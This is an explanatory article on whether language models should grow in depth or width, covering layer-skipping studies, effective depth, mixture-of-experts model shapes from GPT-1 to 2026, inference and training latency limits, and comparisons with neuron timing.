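Residual connections make it easy to test what a layer does after training, because researchers can leave out its correction and pass the vector on unchanged. Csordás and colleagues used this method mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers:

1. They ran the model on a text and recorded the correction each layer made.
2. They ran it again with one layer skipped.
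3. For every later layer, they measured how much its correction had changed, relative to its original size.
4. They kept the largest change over all tokens and texts, in case a layer was needed only occasionally.

A large change means that the later layer relies on the skipped one, directly or through layers in between.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly affected the layers after it. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, although it changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much. The later layers therefore contribute to the prediction, but mostly without building on each other. In a further test, the researchers skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and looked at the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected those tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

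At about the same point, corrections also became smaller relative to the stream and began to strengthen what was already there instead of partly erasing it. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a layer's vector into a prediction as if it came from the final layer. From around the middle of the network, these predictions became steadily more like the final one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token, much as in the averaging explanation for how loss falls with depth.

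### Looking for steps that build on each other

If a model solves a problem by composing sub-results, later steps should happen in later layers, and harder problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested both predictions. They replaced a token's vector at a chosen layer with an uninformative average to see whether the model still needed information from that token after that layer. In arithmetic problems, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, whether the calculation used it early or late. The results were less clear for two-hop questions, such as the one about the country bordering Portugal, but the second half of the network still seemed to contribute little.

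They also calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers that influence later tokens, weighted by the size of their influence. This score did not increase with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. Finally, they tried to use only linear maps to predict the vectors inside a 48-layer Qwen model from those inside an independently trained 28-layer one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

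This is good evidence that these models don't use extra layers in the simplest way, one per step, but weaker evidence that they don't compose results at all. The depth score used only 20 examples for each level of difficulty. The k-hop experiments showed that an extra layer can double the number of hops, so a few more hops might need just one more layer, which would barely change an average over 80 layers. Worked solutions to mathematics problems also include their intermediate results, so a harder problem may need more tokens without needing more computation for any one token.

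Their other results complicate the conclusion further. Qwen 3 32B appeared to use all its layers. It gathered information separately in its early layers and began to combine it across tokens only around layer 40. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, although this finding rests on a few examples inspected by hand. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic hardly changed how it used its depth.

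An analysis of 132 open models found that depth also predicted test scores after controlling for the width of the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. It did not control for the amount of training data, so the deeper models could have scored higher partly because they were trained on more data. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that extra layers are useless.

### From pruned layers to effective depth

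Earlier work had suggested that trained models can do without many of their layers. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that very deep image networks with residual connections relied mainly on much shallower paths through their layers. Gromov and colleagues later removed about half the layers of language models with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but Csordás and colleagues report that such pruning hurt performance in mathematics. Other studies that skipped layers, swapped them or ran them in parallel found the same exception, so layers that hardly matter for recalling facts can still matter for calculation.

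In December 2025, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on the layers a model really uses. They studied Qwen 2.5 models with three measures of where the main computation gives way to refinement:

- **Direction.** The point where the layers' corrections change from opposing the stream to reinforcing it.
- **Prediction gap.** The point where the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
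- **Top tokens.** The point where the five likeliest tokens under the logit lens begin to overlap substantially with the final five.

On school mathematics problems, the models reached these points after the following numbers of layers:

| Model | Total layers | Direction | Prediction gap | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 12 | 24 | 25 |
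| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 41 | 46 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 47 | 58 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues' figures show that deeper models use more layers. By the direction measure, the 64-layer model uses 47, while the 28-layer models use 12 or 17. If extra depth were useless, the number of effective layers would stop growing. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share of effective layers stays roughly constant as models grow, and conclude that large models waste more layers. The measures give different estimates of how many layers are wasted. The 14-billion-parameter model has 17 idle layers by one measure and two by another. For a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prediction gap gave an effective depth of 2 layers on school mathematics and 25 on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

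DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train versions of these Qwen models to write long chains of thought. These versions are much better at hard problems, but Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in their effective depth. Models also did not consistently use more layers for competition mathematics than for a simple test of language understanding. The improvement seems to come from writing more steps rather than doing more computation in each forward pass.

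Hu and colleagues also suggest that wider models gain new capabilities while deeper ones mainly gain precision. They didn't test this directly. The 7-billion-parameter model is wider than the 1.5-billion-parameter one and has the same number of layers, but they measured only how the two models use their depth, not what each can do.

### Narrowing the middle layers

If some layers do less than others, they may not need as many parameters. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width from layer to layer. They tried networks that were wide in the middle, at the beginning, at the end, or at both ends. Networks wide at both ends worked best, although the researchers had first guessed that the middle should be wide.

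In the final design, the layers become narrower until three quarters of the way through the network and then widen again. The narrowest layer is 30% as wide as an ordinary model with the same number of layers and parameters. The 40-layer model with 2 billion parameters is about 3,000 wide at both ends and 480 at its narrowest point, while the ordinary model is 1,600 wide throughout. A narrow layer reads and changes only some of the numbers in the stream, and the rest bypass it unchanged until a wider layer uses them.

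| Parameters | Layers | Loss with constant width | Loss with a narrow middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 16 | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 24 | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 32 | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 40 | 2.751 | 2.726 |

From these results, Wu and colleagues estimate that the new design can match the 2-billion-parameter model with 22% less training compute. Their fitted curves suggest the advantage may increase with size, but the difference in loss fell from 0.039 nats at 500 million parameters to 0.025 at 2 billion. They searched for the best shape only at the three smaller sizes, so the shape they used may not have been ideal for the largest model.

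Much of the benefit also seems to come from the bypass. Replacing the bypassed numbers with zeros in the 500-million-parameter model shrank the improvement from 0.039 to 0.014 nats. The new design has a stream nearly twice as wide as the ordinary one, and it lets information skip layers that don't need it. This resembles the altered residual paths that helped deep networks in other experiments. The result therefore doesn't by itself prove that the middle layers do little.

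The result also doesn't favour fewer layers, since it suggests that a deep network can use fewer parameters by making some of its layers narrow. The narrowest layer has about 9% of the parameters of an ordinary one.

Wu and colleagues found signs that ordinary models waste width as well. In the middle layers of their constant-width model, the tokens' 1,600-entry vectors seemed to vary along very few directions. In the new design they were spread much more evenly. The measure gives most weight to the largest vectors, so a few unusual tokens could exaggerate the effect. But anyone who counts idle layers against depth should also count unused directions against width.

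### Why idle layers are a weak argument for width

Removing layers from a trained model also removes parameters, so a small drop in performance doesn't show what those parameters would have achieved as extra width. In Liu and Gore's formula, for example, the best shape for an 8-billion-parameter model has 55 layers, and training a network with one layer fewer would raise the loss by only about 0.001 nats. The 55-layer shape is still optimal, because removing the same number of parameters by narrowing the network would raise the loss by just as much.

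The cause of the idleness also matters. Layers may do little because depth has little value, because training fails to use it, or because ordinary text rarely needs it. These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Depth has little value | A shallower, wider model of equal size, trained from scratch, matches the deep one even on problems with long chains of steps |
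| Training fails to use depth | Changing the residual path or the training objective makes the same layers more useful |
| Text rarely needs depth | Skipping later layers badly hurts a small share of tokens, and training on more multi-step problems increases the number of layers in use |

Only the first of these would be a good general reason to prefer width, and Ye and colleagues' results on word problems are evidence against it, at least for four-layer networks. Petty and colleagues' results favour width more, because a few layers were enough for most of their tasks, but those tasks may need only a few steps.

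There is direct evidence that training leaves depth unused. With attention residuals, adding depth improved models on the same data where it had not helped standard transformers. Csordás and colleagues also found that models used more of their layers when they were not trained to predict the random questions.

The idea that text rarely needs depth also has some support. Pruning hurts mathematics more than factual knowledge, and small models trained only on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. If this explanation is right, the choice between width and depth depends on what a model is for. A developer who wants the lowest average loss could accept fewer layers, but a model that must do long calculations without writing out the steps would need the depth.

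An experiment could separate these causes by training deep and shallow models of equal size, each well tuned, on text with different amounts of multi-step problems without written solutions. Half the models would use the standard residual path and half an improved one. The experiment would measure how accuracy changes with the number of steps in a problem and how much skipping each layer hurts performance. If shallow models kept up on the longest problems in every version, that would be a strong case for width. The cause would be training if deep models pulled ahead only with the improved path, and the text if they did so only with more multi-step data.

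## The shapes of models in use, from GPT-1 to 2026

We can check claim (c), that large models already grow mainly in width, against the shapes developers have published. The answer is fairly clear for models up to about 2024, but for newer ones it depends on what counts as width.

### Dense models

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 12 layers of width 768 (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) gives the shape of GPT-2, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives that of GPT-3.

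| Model | Year | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 12 | 768 | 64 | 117 million |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 128 | 175 billion |
| PaLM | 2022 | 118 | 18,432 | 156 | 540 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 130 | 405 billion |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 2026 | 64 | 4,096 | 64 | 30 billion |

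PaLM's shape comes from Fahim and Karim, and the Llama figures come from Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The row for Granite, an IBM model, comes from the online *LLM Architecture Gallery* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Such figures can be checked by adding up the weights. Each layer of Llama 3 405B holds about 3.19 billion parameters, so its 126 layers and two vocabulary tables hold about 406 billion, close to the 405 billion in its name.

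These are the growth factors:

| Step | Width multiplied by | Depth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 7.7 | 2 |
| GPT-3 to PaLM | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-1 to PaLM | 24 | 9.8 |

Fahim and Karim's statement that depth has grown faster than width is true only of the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, width grew 16-fold and depth 8-fold. Because the parameter count grows with the square of the width, the layers of GPT-3 hold about 2,048 times as many parameters as those of GPT-1, a factor of 256 from width and 8 from depth. After GPT-3, the largest dense models kept an aspect ratio between about 130 and 156, so width and depth grew roughly in proportion.

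Fahim and Karim contradict the statement themselves in an appendix, where they describe a "silent shift towards width" in the industry. Their example is Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers compared with GPT-3's 96, but GPT-3 is 25 times as large. Brown and colleagues also trained a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with 32 layers of width 4,096. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has the same shape, so there was no shift at this size between 2020 and 2024.

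A weaker version of Fahim and Karim's complaint is correct. Developers have added layers more slowly than width, but still much faster than Fahim and Karim advise. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, depth grew as width to the power 0.75, while their recommended rule gives a power of about 0.35. Under that rule, a network 16 times as wide as GPT-1 would have only about 32 layers.

Even one company's choices don't follow a consistent rule. In the GPT-2 family, the aspect ratio fell from 64 in the smallest model to 33 in the largest. In the GPT-3 family a year later, it fell from 64 to 43 and then rose to 128 as the models got larger.

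### How a mixture of experts works

Most of the largest open models since the end of 2024 are mixtures of experts. Xue, Shi and colleagues (2021) give a standard description of how such a layer works in *Go Wider Instead of Deeper*. After the attention part, each token goes through these steps:

1. A router, which is a small table of weights, turns the token's vector into one score for each expert.
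2. The layer converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It keeps the few largest weights and sets the others to zero.
4. The experts with non-zero weights process the vector. Each is an ordinary feed-forward network that returns m numbers.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, adds the results together and adds the sum to the stream.

Different tokens can go to different experts, and a token can go to different experts in the next layer. Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn. Xue and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss. For each expert, they multiply the share of tokens it receives by its average router weight, then multiply the sum of these products by the number of experts. If each token goes to one of four experts, the penalty is 1 when the tokens are spread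 evenly and close to 4 when they all go to the same expert. The layer also limits how many tokens each expert can process and drops the excess.

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has far more parameters in total than it uses for any one token. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) gives it a width of 6,144 and 256 experts, each with 2,048 inner neurons. The router picks eight of these experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. If each expert has three tables of weights, as in most current designs, it has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 parameters, or about 37.7 million.

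| One GLM-5 layer | All experts | Experts that one token uses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 257 | 9 |
| Inner neurons | 526,336 | 18,432 |
| Parameters | 9.7 billion | 340 million |

If all 78 layers had this form, the experts alone would hold 757 billion parameters, more than the whole model's 744 billion. A few layers must therefore be dense, as the first three are in the earlier GLM-4.5. The model uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, including attention parameters.

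### Whether experts count as width

Experts arguably count as width because they sit side by side. No expert can use another's result from the same layer, so adding experts adds no sequential steps. The 257 experts in a GLM-5 layer are mathematically equivalent to one feed-forward network with 526,336 neurons in which the router switches off all but 18,432. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a survey, also treats experts as a way to build wide transformers and recommends them when a wide feed-forward network no longer fits in one device's memory.

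However, each token uses only 3.5% of those neurons, and the vector that carries its information to the next layer still has 6,144 entries. Liu and Gore's argument for width is that widening this vector lets features overlap less. Adding experts does not reduce that overlap, so their formula gives no reason to expect 256 experts to bring the same benefit as a vector many times as wide.

The table compares several such models. Raschka gives the layer and parameter counts for all of them, and the widths of the GLM models and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The other widths come from the configurations that the developers released with the models. The last column gives the result of the usual formula for a dense network, 12 × m² × ℓ.

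| Model | Released | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Total | Active per token | Dense formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 38 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 94 | 4,096 | 44 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 19 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 38 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 36 | 2,880 | 80 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
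| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 92 | 5,120 | 56 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 29 billion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 78 | 6,144 | 79 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 35 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 62 | 8,192 | 132 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 50 billion |

The dense formula gives the number of active parameters to within about 20% in every case except gpt-oss. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore similar in width and depth to an ordinary dense model with about 37 billion parameters, but it selects from far more feed-forward weights. All of these models have a narrower stream than GPT-3 did in 2020. The largest open models have become narrower since PaLM if width means the size of the stream, but many times wider if it means the number of neurons in a layer.

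It is therefore better to report the number of experts separately than to count it as width or depth. Results about width in dense networks may not apply to experts, and there is little direct evidence. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) tested small models with an unusually large number of experts, each with only eight inner neurons. Adding transformer layers lowered the loss more than adding neurons to each expert. The paper also tried a deeper feed-forward part, in which the chosen experts exchanged intermediate results before giving their output. This version used the same computation per token and had many more parameters, but its loss averaged 4.22 after about a billion tokens, compared with 4.14 for the simpler version. So extra sequential steps did not help by themselves. Adding complete layers may have helped because each one also includes attention and a new choice of experts.

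The recent models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Tencent's Hy4-preview widen the residual stream in another way. They use hyper-connections with four streams, which carry four times as many values from layer to layer without making the layers four times as wide.

### WideNet

Xue and colleagues' *Go Wider Instead of Deeper* was an early, explicit attempt to replace depth with experts. Their model, WideNet, has only one attention layer and one set of experts, which it applies repeatedly. Each repetition has its own normalisation settings, which add very few parameters, and the router selects experts again each time. The main image experiments used four experts, two for each token.

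"Go Wider Instead of Deeper" compared WideNet with ordinary vision transformers (ViTs), which treat patches of an image as tokens, by training both on 1.3 million ImageNet images.

| Model | Times a token passes through a layer | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-L | 24 | 305 million | 77.5% |
| One shared layer, no experts | 24 | 15 million | 76.9% |
| One shared layer, twice as many inner neurons | 24 | 24 million | 75.8% |
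| WideNet-L | 12 | 40 million | 78.2% |
| WideNet-L | 24 | 40 million | 79.5% |
| WideNet-L without sharing | 24 | 406 million | 77.4% |

Like a looped model, WideNet stores a wide, shallow network but runs it as a deep one, using shared parameters in up to 24 sequential layers. Halving the number of repetitions lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points without changing the number of parameters. Despite its title, the paper therefore doesn't show that width can replace sequential steps.

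The comparison with ordinary transformers is also weaker than it looks. ViT-L did worse than the smaller ViT-B, which reached 78.6%, so the larger models were probably overfitting a small dataset. Xue and colleagues found that adding experts made overfitting worse, and that sharing helped because each expert saw more varied tokens. They used more data for text, where extra experts did help. WideNet's average score on four language tasks rose from 84.7 with 4 experts to 85.8 with 16, compared with 85.0 for a version of Google's BERT with slightly more parameters.

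In the third row, doubling the number of neurons in an ordinary shared layer made the model worse, while dividing a similar amount of computation among chosen experts made it better. The improvement seems to have come from the choice of experts rather than from width alone.

### More parameters without more layers

The total number of parameters in a dense model limits its possible shapes, because the total is proportional to m²ℓ. The total does not limit the shape of a mixture of experts in this way. Doubling the number of experts in GLM-5, for example, would add more than 700 billion parameters without changing its width, depth or number of active experts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3, but it has 93 layers, three fewer than GPT-3.

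Raschka's gallery makes it possible to compare successive models from the same developer:

| Developer | Models | Total parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and V4 | 671 billion to 1.6 trillion | 61 to 61 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 | 355 to 744 billion | 92 to 78 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 235 to 397 billion | 94 to 60 |
| MiniMax | M2.5 and M3 | 230 to 428 billion | 62 to 60 |
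| Tencent | Hy3-preview and Hy4-preview | 295 to 770 billion | 80 to 78 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and K3 | 1 to 2.8 trillion | 61 to 93 |
| StepFun | Step 3.5 Flash and Step-5 Preview | 196 to 600 billion | 48 to 92 |

In five of the seven pairs, the number of layers stayed the same or fell while the total parameter count grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. If experts count as width, this is the closest example in practice of claim (b), that depth can stay nearly fixed while all the growth goes into width. But depth rose substantially in the two pairs where the total grew most, so the pattern may hold only for moderate growth. The paired models also differ in ways other than total size. Qwen3.5, for example, has 17 billion active parameters, compared with 22 billion in its predecessor, and uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers.

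GLM is the clearest case. Between the two versions, the stream became 20% wider, the number of layers fell by 15%, and the expert parameters in each layer rose from about 3.8 billion to 9.7 billion. Raschka suspects that Z.ai removed layers to make the model respond faster. If so, we can't infer from Z.ai's decision whether the change lowered the model's loss.

Layers have also become harder to count. Nvidia counts 108 layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it treats the expert parts and the parts that mix tokens as separate layers, whereas an ordinary transformer layer includes one of each. Cohere's Command A+ has 32 layers that run attention and experts in parallel, so each layer has fewer sequential steps than usual. ByteDance's Ouro, a small looped model, runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 in all. These differences can be larger than the changes in the table.

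### What designers' choices can show

Teams copy one another's designs, so their agreement on a shape is much weaker evidence that it is the best one than if they had each searched independently. Raschka describes Kimi K2 as essentially a scaled-up DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3 as nearly a clone of it, and all three have 61 layers, so their shared depth reflects one decision rather than three. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* likewise describes an architecture close to that of earlier Llama models and attributes the improvement mainly to better data and larger-scale training. Meta used scaling-law experiments to choose the number of parameters and training tokens for its largest model, but not the split between width and depth.

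Hardware also influences a model's dimensions. Brown and colleagues write that they chose GPT-3's exact dimensions for efficient computation and an even load across processors, relying on Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape had little effect on the loss. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta divided the layers into groups on different processors, then removed one layer from the first group and one from the last because those processors also handled the vocabulary tables. That would explain why the model has 126 layers rather than 128.

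Models' scores also don't show which shapes are good. The gallery includes scores on an index of many tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The six highest-scoring models have between 40 and 93 layers. The best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, while its predecessor scored 26.0 with the same 70-layer text network. The main difference was further training by reinforcement learning. An improvement this large from training would hide almost any plausible effect of shape.

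Models with a wide range of shapes have been good enough to compete. The aspect ratios in the two tables of model shapes run from 33 to 156. Liu and Gore's formula puts the optimum near 64 and predicts only a small penalty across that range. None of these models comes close to the ratio of about 800 in the 10-layer example, so they don't show whether a network that wide would fail.

The most capable models are also missing from the record, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the shapes of their leading systems. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. The statement doesn't cover width, so the aspect ratio of these models could be higher or lower than GPT-4's.

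## Speed, hardware and the comparison with brains

A deep model can be slower than a wide one with the same loss, because extra chips can share the work inside a layer but cannot run successive layers at the same time. Depth also slows training. When Petty and colleagues timed their largest models, training time grew linearly with depth, so a shallower model of equal size can train on more text in the same time.

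### The minimum time per token

A language model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next, so the time for a forward pass limits how fast it can write. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated this limit for DeepSeek's own mixture of experts. For the highest speed, each chip holds one expert, and every layer has to send each token's vector to nine experts and collect the results:

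1. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token's vector has about 7,000 entries. An entry takes up one byte on the way to the experts and two on the way back.
2. This adds up to 3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000, or about 6 million bytes. A connection that carries 50 billion bytes per second needs 121 microseconds (µs) to move them.
3. The chips alternate between two groups of tokens, so that one group computes while the other communicates. This doubles the time per layer to 242 µs.

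With 61 layers, a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds (ms), so a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system links 72 chips at 900 billion bytes per second, which would reduce the delay to 13.4 µs per layer and allow about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues describe that figure as purely theoretical. The same delays give these limits at other depths:

| Layers | Time per token at 242 µs per layer | Tokens per second | Time per token at 13.4 µs per layer | Tokens per second |
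|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 ms | 138 | 0.40 ms | about 2,500 |
| 100 | 24 ms | 41 | 1.3 ms | about 740 |
| 500 | 121 ms | 8 | 6.7 ms | about 150 |

The table assumes all the networks have the same width. A wider vector takes longer to send, so the delay per layer grows in proportion to width, and replacing layers with width saves less time than the table shows. Doubling the width and using a quarter of the layers keeps the parameter count the same but only halves the time per token. By this rule, the 10-layer network with 8 billion parameters from the first section would be 2.8 times as fast as the 80-layer one, although it has an eighth of the layers.

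Developers can also increase speed without changing the network's shape. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts further tokens using little compute, and the full model then checks those predictions in parallel. *LLMs can be faster*, a list of possible speed-ups on Gwern's website, includes fusing several layers into a single wide one, which works only where the original layers did largely independent work.

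### Splitting the work among chips

In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a tile of every layer's weight matrices. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by 256 vectors at once. One Nvidia A100 chip takes about 25 µs, while four chips, each holding a 2,048 × 2,048 tile, take about 6 µs.

Each chip computes part of a sum, so the chips have to exchange and add their partial results before the next multiplication can start. Wide layers suit this method because doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the length of the vectors. Four times as many chips can then share the layer, each computing and exchanging as much as before. Steinhardt concludes that the time for a forward pass depends on the number of layers, not their width, since a developer can always add chips.

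Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows why this eventually stops working. A standard transformer layer needs four exchanges in sequence, two for attention and two for the feed-forward part. With n chips, each exchange takes roughly 2 × (√n − 1) µs, so adding chips makes the exchanges slower. The minimum time per token is

layers × 4 × exchange time + time to read all the weights from memory / n.

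At large batch sizes, the arithmetic can take longer than reading the weights, in which case the formula uses the arithmetic time instead. Adding chips shortens the second part and lengthens the first, so beyond some number of chips, adding more slows the model down. The table applies the formula to the two 8-billion-parameter networks, assuming two bytes per weight and Nvidia H100 chips, which each read 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

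| Network | Best number of chips | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers × 8,192 | 24 | 0.51 ms | about 1,950 |
| 80 layers × 2,896 | 6 | 1.73 ms | about 580 |

The wide network is 3.4 times as fast here, close to the 2.8 from DeepSeek's calculation, which assumes a different kind of delay. The formula ignores the extra time needed for long texts and limits on how much data the connections between chips can carry. Even so, Erdil found that the fastest commercial services using Nvidia chips ran two Llama 3 models within about a factor of two of the maximum speeds it gives.

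Running attention and the feed-forward part side by side, as Google's PaLM does, reduces the exchanges per layer from four to two. In this formula, that saves as much time as halving the number of layers.

Pipeline parallelism assigns groups of layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. It needs much less communication, since a token's vector moves to another chip only at the end of each group. Deep networks suit it because they have more layers to distribute. But it doesn't speed up any single token, which still has to pass through every layer in turn.

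Chips in a pipeline also sit idle while waiting for work. In training, developers reduce this idle time by cutting each batch (the text processed in one step) into pieces that follow one another through the stages. With s stages and k pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for a fraction (s − 1)/(s − 1 + k) of the time. For eight stages, this is 88% with one piece and 18% with 32 pieces. Better schedules can remove the idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as stages. A deeper pipeline therefore needs smaller pieces or a larger batch, and chips work inefficiently when the pieces are too small.

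### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used a simplified network to estimate how delay and data movement limit a three-month training run. They assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 µs, including communication, however many chips share it. For a 100-layer network, the limit follows in four steps:

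1. Each layer needs two multiplications going forwards and two going backwards, so a training step takes at least 3.6 ms.
2. Three months then allow about 2.2 billion steps.
3. With 4 million tokens in each step, the network can train on at most about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for about 440 trillion parameters, and the total compute is about 2 × 10^31 operations.

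Halving the depth doubles the number of training steps that fit into three months. The run can then train a model twice as large on twice as many tokens, so the limit on compute rises fourfold. The limit would be about 2.5 × 10^32 operations with 30 layers and 9 × 10^29 with 500.

Depth and batch size both tend to grow with the model, so the limit also depends on how fast each grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on depth and fitted a rule to the Chinchilla models, in which the number of layers grows as N^0.27. They cautiously assumed that batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6. Under these rules, a model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly as many as GPT-3, would have 68 layers and take at least ten minutes to train, even with unlimited chips. The table starts from this run and applies different rules for depth.

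| How depth grows | Increase in minimum training time for 100 times the compute | Largest three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 68 layers | 4.6 times | 7 × 10^35 operations |
| As N^0.27 | 8.6 times | 2 × 10^32 |
| As N^(1/3), in proportion to width | 10 times | 5 × 10^31 |

Fixed depth raises the limit more than ten-thousandfold, but this matters little in practice. At September 2024 chip rental prices, a run of 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars, so money would run out before any of these limits applied.

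A lower limit applies above about 2 × 10^28 operations, where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100 chips to spend so much time moving data that adding more becomes inefficient. In late 2024, they thought training runs might reach 10^28 operations in about three years. By their calculation, a group of eight H100s needs a tile of roughly 26,000 × 26,000 weights to stay busy while it exchanges data with other groups over a standard network. The largest weight tables in GPT-3 are slightly smaller than one such tile, and the largest in a network of width 41,000 would each fill almost ten. In their simplified formula, halving the depth also raises the limit on operations fourfold.

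Better hardware would help too. In their simulations, cutting all delays by a factor of ten raises the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 10^29 operations, and giving every chip the fast links found within a group raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31, a 2,500-fold increase. They nevertheless conclude that better connections would add at most a factor of 100, because they consider this best case perhaps unrealistic. The GB200 NVL72 is a step toward it, since it puts 72 chips on fast links instead of eight.

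The largest uncertainty is batch size. If it can grow as fast as DeepSeek researchers reported in 2024, the efficient limit rises to 3 × 10^33 operations without any change in the models' shape. Forecasters who expect depth to stop growing have reason to raise their estimates of the largest efficient run, but at least as much reason to study batch size.

### What width would change in forecasts of speed

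Erdil's formula also predicts how fast models would run if they were a hundred times larger. The figures in the table are for the same H100 chips and follow the growth rules from the first section.

| Network | Layers × width | Best number of chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 32 × 4,096 | 10 | about 1,070 |
| Depth stays fixed | 32 × 41,000 | 208 | about 190 |
| Width grows faster | 64 × 29,000 | 131 | about 120 |
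| Width and depth grow in proportion | 149 × 19,000 | 75 | about 70 |

A large model that keeps the starting network's depth runs 2.7 times as fast as one that grows width and depth in proportion. All the large models are much slower than the starting network, because even the fastest has a hundred times as many weights to read. The ratios are more reliable than the speeds, because newer chips would be faster and a mixture of experts reads only some of its weights for each token.

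This advantage disappears if the shallow model has to write 2.7 times as many tokens to solve the same problem. That could happen on problems with many dependent steps, such as the k-hop task. For such problems, forecasts should use the time to a correct answer rather than tokens per second, which would make the shallow model look better than it is.

Steinhardt studied forward passes because their speed affects how quickly AI systems could do research. He estimated that Chinchilla, with 160 matrix multiplications in sequence, could process a token in about 0.7 ms, while a person takes about 250 ms to read a word. At the same rate, a 500-layer network would need 4.4 ms, still more than 50 times faster than a human reader. The choice between width and depth therefore makes little difference to whether AI can read and write faster than people.

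More serial training could also change which hardware is valuable. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, another page on Gwern's website, puts the chance of a shift to highly serial training below 25%. If it happened, a company with chips 50 times faster per step could complete a training run in half a year, while its competitors would need 25 years. The page is mainly about the number of training steps, but very deep networks would also make low-latency chips more valuable.

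### Brains with deadlines

Neurons are far slower than transistors. Meir, Tevet and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Delay in Brain Dynamics*, estimate that a signal takes several milliseconds to travel between neurons and that a neuron takes several more to respond. The neuron also has to collect its inputs over about 15 ms, because they arrive at different times. If one step takes 15 to 20 ms, a hundred steps would take 1.5 to 2 seconds, and an animal that has to react within a fifth of a second has time for only 10 to 13.

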